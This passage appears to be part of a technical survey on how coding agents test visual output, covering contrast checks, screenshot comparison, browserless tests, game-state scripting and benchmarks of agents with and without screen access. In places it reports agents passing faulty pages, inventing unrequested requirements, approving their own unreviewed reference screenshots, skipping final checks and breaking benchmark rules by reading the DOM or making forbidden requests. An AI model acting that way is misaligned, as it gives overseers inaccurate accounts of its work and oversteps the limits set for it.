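The grey #777777 has the value 119 in all three channels, so s = 119/255 = 0.4667 and c = (0.5217/1.055)^2.4 = 0.1845. The weights add up to 1, so L is also 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1, so the contrast between this grey and white is 1.05/0.2345 = 4.48. The guidelines require at least 4.5 for normal-size text, so this grey fails. The next darker grey, #767676, reaches 4.54 and passes, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart. White on white gives 1.05/1.05 = 1, the lowest possible value.

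The formula tests whether two given colours differ enough in luminance. It is exact, so any errors come from the colours it is given. For example, if a half-transparent layer covers the text, the colours in the style rules differ from those on the screen. Text that passes can still be hard to read for other reasons, such as letters only 6 pixels high.

The contrast calculation doesn't work for text over a photograph because there is no single background colour. White letters have a contrast of 12.6 where the photograph is dark grey (#333333) and 1.6 where it is light grey (#CCCCCC), and one word may cross both. The style rules contain only the image's file name, not its colours. A program could hide the text, take a screenshot and calculate the contrast at each pixel behind the letters, but somebody would have to decide whether to use the worst pixel or the average. The photograph may also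 be cropped differently at another window width, which puts other pixels behind the word. Panchekha and colleagues used a separate claim that text does not overlap an image at all. This can be proved, but many banners that people read without difficulty would fail it.

### Comparison with an approved screenshot

A visual regression test renders a page in a fixed environment, compares the new screenshot with a stored one and reports the pixels that differ. It doesn't define what a good page looks like. If there are differences, a developer either approves the new screenshot, which becomes the reference, or repairs the page. A pass is evidence that the page looks the same, within the test's tolerance, as when somebody approved it.

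The tolerance can hide a serious fault. A 1,280 by 800 screenshot has 1,024,000 pixels, so a tolerance of 1 per cent allows 10,240 of them to change. A 100 by 40 button covers 4,000 pixels, or 0.39 per cent of the screenshot, so it can vanish from the page and the test will still pass. If the screenshot is cropped to 200 by 100 pixels around the button, the same loss changes 20 per cent of the pixels and the test fails.

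A tolerance of zero causes false alarms, because a new browser version may draw the edges of letters slightly differently. A harmless extra line near the top can also shift everything below it and change far more pixels than a missing button. Yadav found a related problem when comparing mirrored screenshots with right-to-left ones. Some faulty components differed by only 0.2 per cent and some correct ones by as much as 0.6 per cent, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

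*Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (2021) measured both missed changes and false alarms. The researchers altered recorded pages, for instance by changing text or deleting a container's contents, and counted how many of the visible changes each comparison method detected. They also gave each method pairs of pages with no visible change, which it should have accepted.

| What the comparison uses | Visible changes detected (of 3,042) | Harmless pairs accepted (of 6,013) |
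|---|---|---|
| HTML tags of the whole page | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| Colour histogram of the whole page | 95.6% | 48.0% |
| Tags and images of page fragments, with a record of parts that normally vary | 98.7% | 90.6% |

The histogram method falsely flagged 1,964 of 4,620 pairs that nobody had altered. An agent that gets so many false alarms has a strong reason to approve whatever appears. The fragment method did much better because it compares smaller pieces and allows some of them, such as changing data, to differ.

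In practice, visual tests do lead developers to visual faults. Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues examined 307 proposed code changes in which people discussed the results of these tests (*What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?*, 2026). Of 189 issues, 75 concerned layout, 52 appearance (such as a box that had changed size) and 28 colour. One colour change came from an earlier edit to unrelated files, which no one had expected to affect the display. The study does not show how many faults the tests missed.

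It also contains a case where the reference was wrong. The test reported a difference, and a developer argued that the new picture showed the correct grid, while the approved reference had a column that was too wide. Earlier runs had passed because the page matched that faulty reference. When an agent has just built a page, the same risk exists from the start, because the agent can save its own first screenshot as the reference without anyone having looked at it.

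An agent without vision can still make good use of pixel comparison when its task is to reorganise code without changing how the page looks, and a person has already approved the page. Any reported difference is then suspect, so the agent doesn't have to judge the picture itself. If the task is to redesign the page, differences are expected, and the agent can't tell from the count of changed pixels whether they are the right ones.

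### The case for tests without a browser

In *Vaadin Browserless Testing for AI Generated Web Apps*, Martinelli (2026) argues for testing without a browser because agents work so fast that verification has replaced typing as the bottleneck. Vaadin, a Java framework for web interfaces, runs the interface components on the server, so a test can fill in a name, click Save, run the validation, write to a real database and read the confirmation message inside one process. According to Martinelli, this takes milliseconds, compared with seconds for a similar test in Playwright, so the agent can run the whole suite after every change.

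The other argument for Martinelli's tests is reliability. Browser tests sometimes fail because a page loaded slowly, and the agent then uses tokens investigating a fault that does not exist. Martinelli's tests do not depend on network or browser timing, so a failure points to the code. They also produce a single coverage figure for the interface and server code together, which the build can enforce.

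This is a good argument for testing behaviour. A renamed data field or a wrong validation rule breaks these tests within a second, and no screenshot would show the fault as clearly. But the argument is about failing tests. When the test passes, the confirmation message exists as a component on the server, and no browser has positioned it, coloured it or placed it in front of other elements. Martinelli keeps a small set of Playwright tests for the critical user journeys.

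Writing browserless tests also requires knowing the code's structure. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents build whole applications from product-level instructions. The evaluators could not write tests inside the framework for interfaces they had never seen, so they tested from outside, through a browser or web requests. An agent testing its own application doesn't have this problem because it knows the structure.

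The speed advantage may be smaller for layout checks than for complete user journeys. Yadav's measurements took a median of 55 milliseconds per component for one rendering and 110 for two. Yadav measured isolated components, and a full application would take longer to start and load. Still, an agent could run such checks after every change to a component and run the slower user journeys later.

### Seeded style faults

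To measure a test suite, researchers put faults into a program and count how many the suite detects. Walsh, McMinn and Kapfhammer (2015) did this for style faults in *Automatic Detection of Potential Layout Faults Following Changes to Responsive Web Pages*, using an earlier version of ReDeCheck that compares a page with its previous version. They made 100 altered copies of five live pages, changing one number in the style rules of each copy: a width, a margin, padding or the window size at which the layout switches. Twelve changes had no effect on the page. The tool detected 80 of the other 88, or 91 per cent, without a false alarm. The eight it missed moved elements very slightly, and the researchers could not see those differences either.

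That result is for a specialised tool, but Yadav also compared everyday tools on six deliberately introduced faults in right-to-left layout. The accessibility checker axe-core found none, Playwright's check of whether a user can operate an element found one, and Stylelint, which reads the style rules without rendering the page, found two. Yadav's own program found all six, but Yadav also wrote the faults, and six are too few to estimate a general detection rate. The comparison does show that a page can pass several everyday checks and still have its layout the wrong way round.

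*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent measurement of ordinary test suites, studied projects that use Jest, a popular JavaScript test tool. A Jest snapshot stores a component's output as text and fails when the text changes. With snapshots, the projects' test suites detected a median of 36.5 per cent of seeded faults, about 1.3 times as many as without them. The faults were changes to JavaScript, such as a reversed condition or an emptied string, and none of the 16 kinds targeted style rules.

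Snapshots might detect some style faults. Watanabe and colleagues state that snapshots cannot catch layout shifts or styling errors, because they record structure. But a snapshot that Fujita and colleagues print includes style rules, such as a position and a stacking order, because that project keeps its styles with its components. Changing a number in those rules would make the test fail. The snapshot could not show whether the new number was a fault or a repair, and it would stay the same if a change elsewhere pushed the component off the screen.

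Researchers can now deliberately introduce style faults in large numbers. *DiffSpot* (2026) uses 13 kinds of single-property change, from letter spacing to rounded corners, and *ScreenProof* (2026) adds overlaps, overflows and weak contrast. Both use the faults to test models that judge screenshots. No published study appears to have run the ordinary test suites of many projects against such faults. The nearest parallel is *GameEngineBench* (2026), which covers a networked game engine. The full test suites detected 65 of 67 seeded "distributed" faults, but unit and integration tests missed 55 of those 65. Of those 55, 51 were caught only by tests that inspected a client's copy of the game world.

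A team can measure how well its own test suite detects style changes with the method of Walsh and colleagues, which is to change one number in the style sheet, run the tests, restore the number and repeat a hundred times. A suite that runs in jsdom and never loads the style sheet will detect none of the changes.

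## Tool studies: testing a game by running it through code

A layout check measures page elements, but a game drawn on a canvas has only one to measure, the canvas itself. For *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games* (2022), Macklon, Antoszko and colleagues built a small game with a ship, trees and a Viking who catches flying logs. A test can read the canvas's size and position and send clicks to it, but it can't learn from the DOM or the accessibility tree where the Viking is or whether a log has landed.

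The missing information is in the game's own variables, and an agent that writes the game can make them readable.

### State, seeds and the clock

OpenAI's *Develop Web Game*, a set of instructions for Codex, requires each game to include a function, `render_game_to_text`, that returns a short text description of the game's current state. The text gives the player's position and speed, the enemies, the timers and the score, in enough detail to play the game without seeing it. A test can hold the right-arrow key for eight frames and check that the player's x coordinate has increased.

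This function is separate from the drawing code, so if the drawing code skips the enemies by mistake, the text still lists them. OpenAI therefore also requires the agent to open the screenshots, compare them with the text and treat the screenshots as the source of truth. A text-only model can't do this check.

Randomness makes failures hard to repeat. A random number generator computes its whole sequence from a starting number called the seed, so a game that always starts from the same seed can send the same enemies at the same moments in every run. JavaScript's built-in generator doesn't accept a seed, so either the game needs its own generator or the test has to replace the built-in one.

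However, a fixed seed covers only one sequence of events. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, give the example of a key item that drops 0.5 per cent of the time instead of the intended 50 per cent. A tester learns little about the drop rate from a run with one seed and one defeated enemy. In ten such runs with different seeds, the chance of never getting the item is 1 in 1,024 at the intended rate and 95 per cent at the faulty one.

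Tests also need to control the game's time, because a busy machine runs a game unevenly. OpenAI's instructions recommend a function for this, `advanceTime(ms)`. In the sample code, `advanceTime(1000)` updates the game 60 times, by a sixtieth of a second each, and then draws one frame. Two minutes of play take 7,200 updates, which a computer may finish in seconds.

According to Playwright's *class clock*, the tool can replace the browser's date, timers and animation callbacks with fake ones, which lets a test control time from outside the game. Its fast-forward command fires each due timer at most once, which gem.sh's *class Playwright::Clock* compares to closing a laptop and reopening it later. A game loop that should have run 7,200 times may run only once. The `runFor` command instead fires the callbacks along the way.

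A controlled clock can hide faults too. Suppose a bullet travels 1,200 pixels per second in a game that scales movement by elapsed time. At 60 updates a second, it moves 20 pixels at a time and can't skip a wall 30 pixels thick. On a phone that runs at 20 updates a second, it moves 60 pixels at a time and can pass through the wall. A test that always advances the game by a sixtieth of a second will never reproduce this fault.

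### Calling jump() and pressing the space bar

Suppose an agent writes a platform game in Godot, a free game engine. Its test calls `jump()`, advances the game clock a little and checks that the character has risen. The test passes, but when a player presses the space bar, nothing happens, because the agent never bound that key to the jump action. The test missed the fault because it called `jump()` directly instead of simulating the key press.

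Godot offers two ways to start earlier. The command `action_press` simulates the named action "jump", and the copy of Godot's class reference at git.objectionable.solutions recommends `parse_input_event` for simulating an actual input event. An answer in the forum thread *Can I simulate my own InputEventKey events?* shows how to do this for the space bar: create a key event, set its key to space, mark it as pressed and pass it to the engine.

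| How the test starts the jump | What it skips | Result when the space bar is unbound |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `jump()` | Key, binding and action | Passes |
| Simulates the action "jump" | Key and binding | Passes if the game checks the action's state |
| Sends a space-bar event through the engine | Keyboard and operating system | Fails, because the character stays on the ground |

Even the last test starts inside the engine. Godot's *Using InputEvent* explains that a real key press goes from the operating system to the main window, and that an embedded window with focus receives it before the rest of the game. These details matter in practice, as in one retro game maker where entities did not respond to input at all.

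A longer script sends many such events and checks the state between them. Whisker, a testing framework for games and other programs in the teaching language Scratch, sends inputs before each step of the program and checks the resulting state afterwards, as *Search-based Testing for Scratch Programs* (2020) describes. A script can send inputs at set times or, as *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022) adds, when a condition holds. The instruction "jump when the gap is 20 pixels away" still works after someone changes the walking speed, while "jump after 1.5 seconds" may not.

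Testing a game through code requires knowing which inputs lead to the parts worth testing. Random inputs are often enough for simple programs, but *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (2022) reports that even conventional automated search often fails to reach a game's advanced states.

### Finding a route to the goal

Sometimes arithmetic can rule out a route before anyone plays. If a character leaves the ground at speed v and gravity is g, its height after t seconds is:

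> height = vt − gt²/2

With a jump speed of v = 10 and gravity of g = 20, the character rises to a height of v²/2g = 100/40 = 2.5 units. If a 3-unit wall blocks the only path, nobody can finish the level, and the agent can work this out without a picture. Raising the jump speed to 11 gives a height of 121/40 = 3.025 units, just enough to clear the wall.

The formula assumes that the game has no double jumps, springs or ledges to grab. It also treats time as continuous, while a game moves in steps. At 60 steps a second, the same jump peaks at 2.42 units if the program updates speed before position, and at 2.58 if it updates position first. To tell whether the jump clears a wall of 2.45 units, the agent has to run the game's own update code.

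*An Integrated Framework for AI Assisted Level Design in 2D Platformers* (2018) extends the calculation to whole levels. For each pair of platforms, the tool generates jumps from standing, walking and running starts, as well as double jumps, and checks whether any of them reaches the other platform. At a running speed of 4 units per second, the jump above crosses a gap of 4 units between platforms of equal height, but only 2.9 units if the far platform is 2 units higher. The tool records one-way connections because a player may be able to drop from a ledge but not jump back up. If no chain of connections leads from the start to the exit, the level needs to be changed.

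When a level has enemies or moving platforms, a testing tool has to search through the game's states. A common method, A\*, repeatedly explores the state with the lowest total of path length so far and estimated length remaining. *Integrating Automated Play in Level Co-Creation* (2019) describes a Mario level editor that uses A\* to draw a path, if one exists, between any two points the designer clicks, so the designer can test a level without being good enough to complete it.

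If a search finds a sequence of inputs and the real game reaches its end when a script replays them, the goal is reachable in the weak sense. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the goal is unreachable. *Mario Level Generation From Mechanics Using Scene Stitching* (2020) reports that a well-known A\* player won only 52 per cent of the original *Super Mario Bros.* levels tested, although people have been completing those levels for decades. The search in *Illuminating the Space of Beatable Lode Runner Levels* (2021) stops after 100,000 states, so it may reject levels that a player could beat. The result can also depend on the computer. The study *MarioGPT* (2023) ran its A\* player five times on each of 250 generated levels because the player's performance varies with the available computing power.

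A simplified search that leaves out gravity or enemies can also accept an impossible level. The jump calculation is more reliable for its narrow purpose because even the most skilled player can't jump more than 2.5 units.

The usual problem in large 3D worlds is a place where the player gets stuck or falls through the floor. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) describes a program that saves checkpoints across the map and repeatedly explores from the promising ones. The program covered a world of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres within 10 hours on one machine.

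### Writing code against the application's internals

Playing a game to a late stage is slow and may fail for reasons unrelated to the fault under test. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents write code that operates the application and can change its internal state. An agent starts with a screenshot and a document that lists the application's features and main variables. For up to 250 turns, it writes Playwright scripts and receives their return values and errors, along with a new screenshot. It then gives a verdict and a list of bugs. Because the agents see screenshots, the results apply to code and pictures together.

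The benchmark, CATTest, contains 102 web applications, including 19 games. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote each in one attempt from a long specification. The researchers planted no bugs. People and several models searched the applications for bugs, and annotators then tried to reproduce each reported bug by hand and checked it against the code. They confirmed 190 bugs, 37 of them in games, and 17 of the 19 games had at least one. A test that pauses the shooting game Neon Purge only during a fight would miss one of these bugs, in which pausing during the countdown between waves does not stop the countdown, and the pause screen then stays up.

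Hong and colleagues compared three ways for Claude Opus 4.7 to test applications, which were using Playwright scripts, controlling the mouse and keyboard, and reading the code without running it. The scores in the table are averages over the applications. An application without known bugs scores 100 if the agent reports no bugs and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Known bugs found (score) | Reports that match a known bug (score) | Minutes per application | Total cost |
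|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright scripts | 42.6 | 38.3 | 9.1 | $181 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 32.9 | 27.8 | 13.9 | $311 |
| Code review only | 35.9 | 10.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

Scripts found more bugs than mouse control and used fewer tokens (0.89 billion versus 1.96 billion) because one script can perform a long interaction and return exact values, while mouse control needs a model call and a new screenshot for each small step. Code review found slightly more bugs than mouse control but produced many more reports that matched no known bug. The comparison may favour scripts somewhat, since some of the known bugs came from earlier runs of the same framework.

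No other model did better than Opus 4.7 at finding bugs. GPT-5.5 scored 39.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.5. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may find more. Opus 4.7 gave the correct overall verdict for 83 per cent of the applications, but 79 of the 102 had bugs, so a tester that gave every application a failing verdict would have been right 77 per cent of the time. Without the project document, the model's score for finding bugs fell from an average of 40.6 to 27.2.

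The most instructive success is GPT-5.5's test of Cosmic Surge, a shooting game in which a boss appears after two minutes and a harder round follows its defeat. The agent downloaded the page's source, inserted a helper inside the function that holds the game's private variables, and reloaded the altered page. It could then read and overwrite those variables. It placed a single enemy in front of the player, and the first kill scored 200 points instead of 100 because the game wrongly counted it as part of a combo. The agent then set the timer to 119.95 seconds, and the boss appeared within 0.3 seconds. After killing the boss through the helper, the agent found that the boss's bullets carried over into the next round.

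Other runs failed even though the agent had the evidence. In a countdown timer, each cell displayed two digits instead of one. Opus 4.7 counted eight digits where there should have been four, explained the extra ones as a card in mid-flip, and passed the page. In a node editor, it ran 32 scripts but dragged with the mouse only four times, always inside the canvas, and missed three of the four known bugs. In a gardening shop with no known bugs, it invented requirements, such as a stock count that falls after a sale, and reported three faults.

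### Starting from the state under test

*GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sets the game's state directly for each test. It breaks a game's specification into small tests, each with a starting state, a short interaction and an expected result. To test a boss fight, it creates the boss, places the player in the arena, sets the health and quest variables, and plays for only a few moments. A vision-language model judges the screenshots and logs, with programmed checks where possible.

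The team tried this on 100 generated web games and compared the verdicts with those of three human players. With GPT-5.4, the method agreed with the players' majority verdict on 92.2 per cent of the specification's points and took 443 seconds on average. An agent that had to play the game to check each point agreed on 58.8 per cent and took 7,356 seconds. Much of that gap comes from points the playing agent left undecided, which counted as disagreements. When it passed a point, the human players agreed 96.8 per cent of the time.

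Jia and colleagues' method agreed with the players on 92.2 per cent of the points, but the published figures imply that a program that passed everything would have agreed on about 81 per cent, the share the players passed. The method rejected nothing that the players accepted, but it passed about four in ten of the points they had failed, and about five in ten with Claude Opus 4.6.

Setting the game's state directly also skips the route a player would take to reach it. A script can place the player beyond the 3-unit wall and test the boss fight, and the test can pass even though no player can reach the boss.

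### Agents that play through the game state

Riot Games has built an agent, which Maniar and Banatt call Buddy, that has to find its own way through a game. They tested it in an unpublished 3D role-playing game, so the models could not have learned the solution from the internet. Buddy uses commands such as "go to this position" or "talk to this character", and the game returns the result as structured text. Buddy can also request a screenshot when it gets stuck.

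Told to "win the game", Buddy completed the quests in 12 of 13 attempts across five models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the median cost of a run was $0.69. The player could not die in these runs and won every fight instantly, so the results show that the quests can be completed but not that the combat works.

The researchers also planted 48 bugs, one in each of 48 quests. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and Argon found 10. A judging model with access to the game's code classified none of Astra's reports as false alarms, compared with 10.7 per cent of Argon's. After a successful run, a coding agent can turn the recorded actions into a script that runs without calling a model. One such script completes the whole game in 7.6 minutes, so a developer can rerun it after every change.

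*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes reaching a game state from judging it, and Buddy's scripts do more reaching than judging. They confirm that the quest still ends. They also share the weakness of the `jump()` test, because Buddy can choose a dialogue option through the game state even if a player can't click it on the screen. Benchmarks such as GameCraft-Bench include the screen in the test by grading complete games through play.

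### Comparing the drawing with the game's own records

Macklon and colleagues check the picture itself using a list that many canvas games already keep. In games built with PixiJS, a popular drawing library, this list stores each object's position, size, rotation and source image. The test freezes the game, takes a screenshot and copies the list. It then transforms each object's source image as the list specifies, masks the parts that other objects cover, and compares the result with the same area of the screenshot. If the Viking is invisible, the list still gives his position, but the screenshot shows only background there.

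The researchers introduced 24 visual bugs, including wrong colours, blurred logs and trees in the wrong layer, and tested each one ten times. Three of their four ways of comparing the images detected every bug in every run. Ordinary comparison of whole screenshots detected 44.6 per cent, and detected the invisible Viking in only one of ten runs. The flying logs appear in random places, so two correct screenshots can differ more than a correct one and a faulty one. They set the thresholds so that neither method raised a false alarm on a set of bug-free runs.

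A text-only agent can use this method because the comparison returns numbers. But the method has been tested on only one game, and it depends on the list and the source images being correct. If the game's logic puts the ship in the wrong place, the list and the screenshot still match and the test passes. A game that draws its characters as plain circles and rectangles has no source images to compare.

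### Reading the screen, reacting and knowing the goal

A dark blue enemy on a dark blue sky can match its source image perfectly and still be hard to see. A scripted player avoids it easily because the game state lists its exact position, but a person may never notice it.

Timing is a similar problem. An enemy that appears 200 pixels away and approaches at 1,000 pixels per second arrives in 0.2 seconds. A program can respond in the next frame, after about 0.02 seconds, but a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react. *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (2018) used a superhuman A\* agent to judge whether levels were playable, which doesn't show whether a person could react in time. A coding agent can delay each scripted response by 0.25 seconds and run the search again. This rules out some unfair levels, though players differ and also get tired or distracted.

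A route search starts with the goal's coordinates, so it doesn't test whether a player would know where to go. Buddy tests more of this because it has to learn its tasks from the characters' dialogue, and the planted bugs included directions that didn't match the task. But it receives the dialogue as complete text, while a player might have to read small letters before the dialogue box closes. In OpenAI's *Create browser-based games*, Codex tests controls and visuals in a live browser, but the person who asked for the game is still expected to try it, send screenshots and request gameplay changes.

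## Controlled experiments: agents with and without the screen

The screen can show a coding agent what a program is supposed to do, for example when a customer's drawing appears only inside the application, and whether the program does it. Several research groups have run the same agents with and without the screen, and the measured gains from having it range from zero to 80 percentage points. Much of that variation depends on which of the two kinds of information the agents were missing.

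### The same repairs at two levels of access

Wang and colleagues use 105 repair tasks: 36 on websites, 29 in games, 20 in mobile apps and 20 in DevOps, the software that runs and monitors online services. In the main comparison, each model tries each task once at each level of access, with the same instructions and hidden tests. The code-only agents work from the source code and command output, while the others also get screenshots and can use a mouse and keyboard.

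Agents in this code-only condition lack more than vision. The rules forbid browser automation and direct requests to the running application, so the agents can't measure rectangles or colours, which they could do without vision if they had a browser. The experiment therefore compares agents that see and operate an application with agents that have no contact with it while it runs.

GPT-6-Astra's average success rate across the four areas was 11.3 per cent without the screen and 59.9 per cent with it. In DevOps, the rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent.

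Much of this gain follows from the design of the tasks. In 42 of them, the instruction and the readable code specify the required behaviour. In the other 63, some of the requirements are in material that the code-only agents can't view, such as an imported drawing, the rules that a live service displays, or a picture of a reference card. The averages for eight models show how much this matters:

| Area | Where the requirements are | Tasks | Success without the screen | Success with the screen | Difference in points |
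|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Source or instruction | 22 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.0 |
| Web | Application material | 14 | 8.9% | 50.9% | +42.0 |
| Game | Source or instruction | 20 | 10.6% | 10.0% | −0.6 |
| Game | Application material | 9 | 2.8% | 26.4% | +23.6 |
| DevOps | Application material | 20 | 0.6% | 48.8% | +48.1 |
| Mobile | Application material | 20 | 0.6% | 39.4% | +38.8 |

In one mobile task, an app has to animate a set of gears according to an imported assembly drawing. GPT-6-Astra worked out all 23 driving connections from the drawing and implemented the motion. GPT-5.6-Sol had the same access but chose the wrong rim at two compound gears, so its gears turned incorrectly. A code-only agent never receives the drawing, and because a human programmer without it would fail too, the agent's failure is weak evidence of whether it can check a rendered interface.

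The averages also hide large differences between models. The screen helped the strongest model, GPT-6-Astra, even when it could read the full requirements in the source or instruction. On the 22 Web tasks of this kind, it succeeded on 6 without the screen and 12 with it. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 6 to 8, and none of the other six models in the average improved.

On the corresponding Game tasks, the eight models together made 17 successful repairs without the screen and 16 with it, so the 0.6-point loss is one repair in 160 attempts. Results also vary a good deal between runs. GPT-6-Astra succeeded on 37.9 per cent of all Game tasks in the run used for this comparison, but averaged 50.6 per cent over three runs.

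### Correct repairs that earned no credit

A repair counts as a success only if the code passes the hidden tests and the agent followed the rules of its condition. In the Web and Mobile tasks, an agent with screen access must have viewed screenshots and must not have read the DOM, fetched data by direct web requests or used other forbidden routes. These rules keep the two conditions separate, but they also make the success rate depend on whether the agent followed them, not only on the quality of the repair.

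The rules had a large effect on the Web results. Each model tried 36 tasks per condition:

| Model | Correct repairs without the screen | Correct repairs with the screen | Of the latter, counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 18 | 0 |
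| Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 | 21 | 20 |

In total, agents with screen access made 35 correct repairs that earned no credit, while agents without it made one such repair. If only the correctness of the code counts, the average gain on all Web tasks rises from 16 to 28 points.

Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 35 belong to the tasks with requirements in the source or instruction, but their totals show that some do not. Claude Sonnet 5 made 18 uncredited repairs, and only 14 Web tasks have such requirements, so at least four of its repairs were on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten. It had already succeeded on six of the 14 tasks, leaving eight it could repair, so at least two of its repairs were also on other tasks.

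This means the 22 tasks that showed no gain had between 6 and 35 additional correct repairs. Eight models made 176 attempts at these tasks, with 42 credited successes in each condition. If only the correctness of the repair counts, the screen adds at least 3 percentage points and at most 20. The lower figure assumes that the one uncredited repair without the screen was also on these tasks. By this measure, the screen does help on websites. For games its effect remains close to zero, between −0.6 and +2.5 points, because only five correct repairs went uncredited there.

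The extra repairs are still weak evidence that images help. In four cases, a model that had succeeded without the screen made a correct repair with it but lost the credit. All four involved forbidden web requests or structured page data, which means the agent had read the running application as text. Claude Sonnet 5 also received a median of 9.5 images per Web attempt. Its rise from 3 correct repairs to 18 suggests that access to the running application helps, but doesn't show whether the images or the text made the difference. A third group of agents with browser measurements but no images could settle this, but the experiment didn't include one.

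### A restarted puzzle and a lost selection

Two of the repairs show what an agent can do without the screen, and what it can miss even with it.

In the puzzle game *2048*, the player slides numbered tiles around a board. The benchmark's version had a bug that let a key held down during a restart move the tiles on the new board. Claude Fable 5 fixed it without the screen. It loaded the game's modules into Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and substituted its own timers and event handlers. It then simulated held keys and restarts and checked the resulting boards. The fix passed the hidden tests, which run similar checks with three different seeds. The instruction fully described the bug, which was in the game's state, so a picture of the board would have added little.

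The other repair concerns a drawing application that did not properly resize objects inside frames. Help text in the page's code explained the correct behaviour. GPT-6-Astra, with screen access, repaired the resizing and then tried dragging the object beyond the edge of its frame, which made the application lose the selection. The agent changed the code that decides which object is under the pointer so that it also included objects outside their frames. It then repeated the drag, and this repair passed.

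GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had the same access and also repaired the resizing, but both submitted code that still lost the selection. GPT-5.6-Sol had experimented with the relevant code, then undone its changes. An agent could discover the second fault from the screen only if it thought to drag the object out of its frame and then followed up on what happened.

Agents often skip such checks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 116 attempts in which an agent with screen access changed the code. They estimate that on Web tasks, 61.3 per cent of agents that checked the interface after their last edit made a correct repair, compared with 5.7 per cent of those that did not. Agents may skip the check on tasks where they are already failing, so this difference does not measure the effect of checking. In games, the rates were much closer, at 16.6 and 12.8 per cent.

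In the games, only 7 of the 31 reviewed agents clearly made this final check. Eleven did not, and the records for the other 13 are unclear. The near-zero result for games may therefore come partly from agents that could use the screen but didn't.

Some game faults are also hard to find by looking. In Core Ball, the player shoots pins onto a rotating core. One agent replayed four successful shots and a restart, and its build passed. The build still failed the hidden tests because the game handled each impact at the next simulation step instead of at the exact moment of contact. A pin the game had rejected also still occupied its place on the core.

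The reverse happened with a form for selecting recipients. Direct tests of the changed code passed, but the browser still showed the fault. The agent concluded that the browser was running an old build. A code-only agent would have had no sign of this problem.

### More ways to look at a Godot project

*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 333 tasks in Godot. The tasks come from online tutorials and include building a menu with three panels and making a walking animation from a sheet of small pictures. The agents edit the project's files. Test scripts that run inside Godot then grade the result.

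The researchers offered two kinds of visual help. One is a tool that returns a screenshot of Godot's editor, where developers arrange the parts of a game. The other is a set of instructions for recording a video of the running game, which the models usually split into still images. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by each model in its own company's agent software:

| Model | No added help | Editor screenshots | Video instructions | Both |
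|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.9 | 37.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 53.8 |

GPT-5.4 gained the most, solving about 36 more tasks with both kinds of help. Its median cost per task rose from $0.16 to $0.52 and its median token use from 188,000 to 865,000, so some of the improvement may come from the model working longer. Gemini 3 Flash solved about four fewer tasks with both kinds of help, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

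All three models tested with each option did better with video alone than with video and screenshots. Video shows movement and the view from the game's own camera, which editor screenshots do not. These advantages don't explain why adding screenshots to video would make the results worse, and Chi and colleagues describe the finding as surprising.

The agents without added help could still run Godot and open the project's image files, and their prompt told them that they were visual agents and could use images and videos. Recording is a standard Godot function, so the video group received a command for something the others could already do. According to Chi and colleagues, agents without the command often ignored or misused this function. The experiment measures the benefit of making it easier to look, and the benefit over an agent with no vision at all could be larger.

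Even agents that looked at the screen often lacked knowledge of the engine. Among the failures of the four best setups, 63.4 per cent involved a part of the game that was missing or in the wrong place in Godot's tree of game elements. In 15.3 per cent, the agent had chosen the wrong part of a sheet of pictures. A language model sorted the failures, and one failure can belong to several groups. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to connect falling rain to a splash effect. It wrote the correct setting but attached it to the rain's material, where it does nothing, instead of to the element that produces the rain. A recording might have shown that the splashes were missing, but the agent would still have needed to know where the setting belongs.

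### Rebuilding desktop programs from pictures

*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 984 tasks. In each, the agent gets screenshots of a real Linux desktop program and instructions on how its pages connect, and has to reproduce the program in PySide6, a Python toolkit for desktop interfaces. All the agents can see the target, but only some can see their own result, so the experiment more directly tests whether seeing the result helps agents check their work.

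The system, VF-Coder, divides the work among three agents that all use Gemini 3 Flash. A planner assigns the tasks, an operator runs the program and looks for faults with a mouse and keyboard, and a fixer changes the code. The researchers removed the visual feedback in two steps:

| Version | Tasks solved | Visual score (0 to 1) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator: the system debugs from source code and command output | 24.79% | 0.5193 | $0.135 |
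| The operator sees the program and describes faults to the fixer in words | 27.64% | 0.5390 | $0.196 |
| The fixer also receives a screenshot of each fault | 28.29% | 0.5584 | $0.206 |

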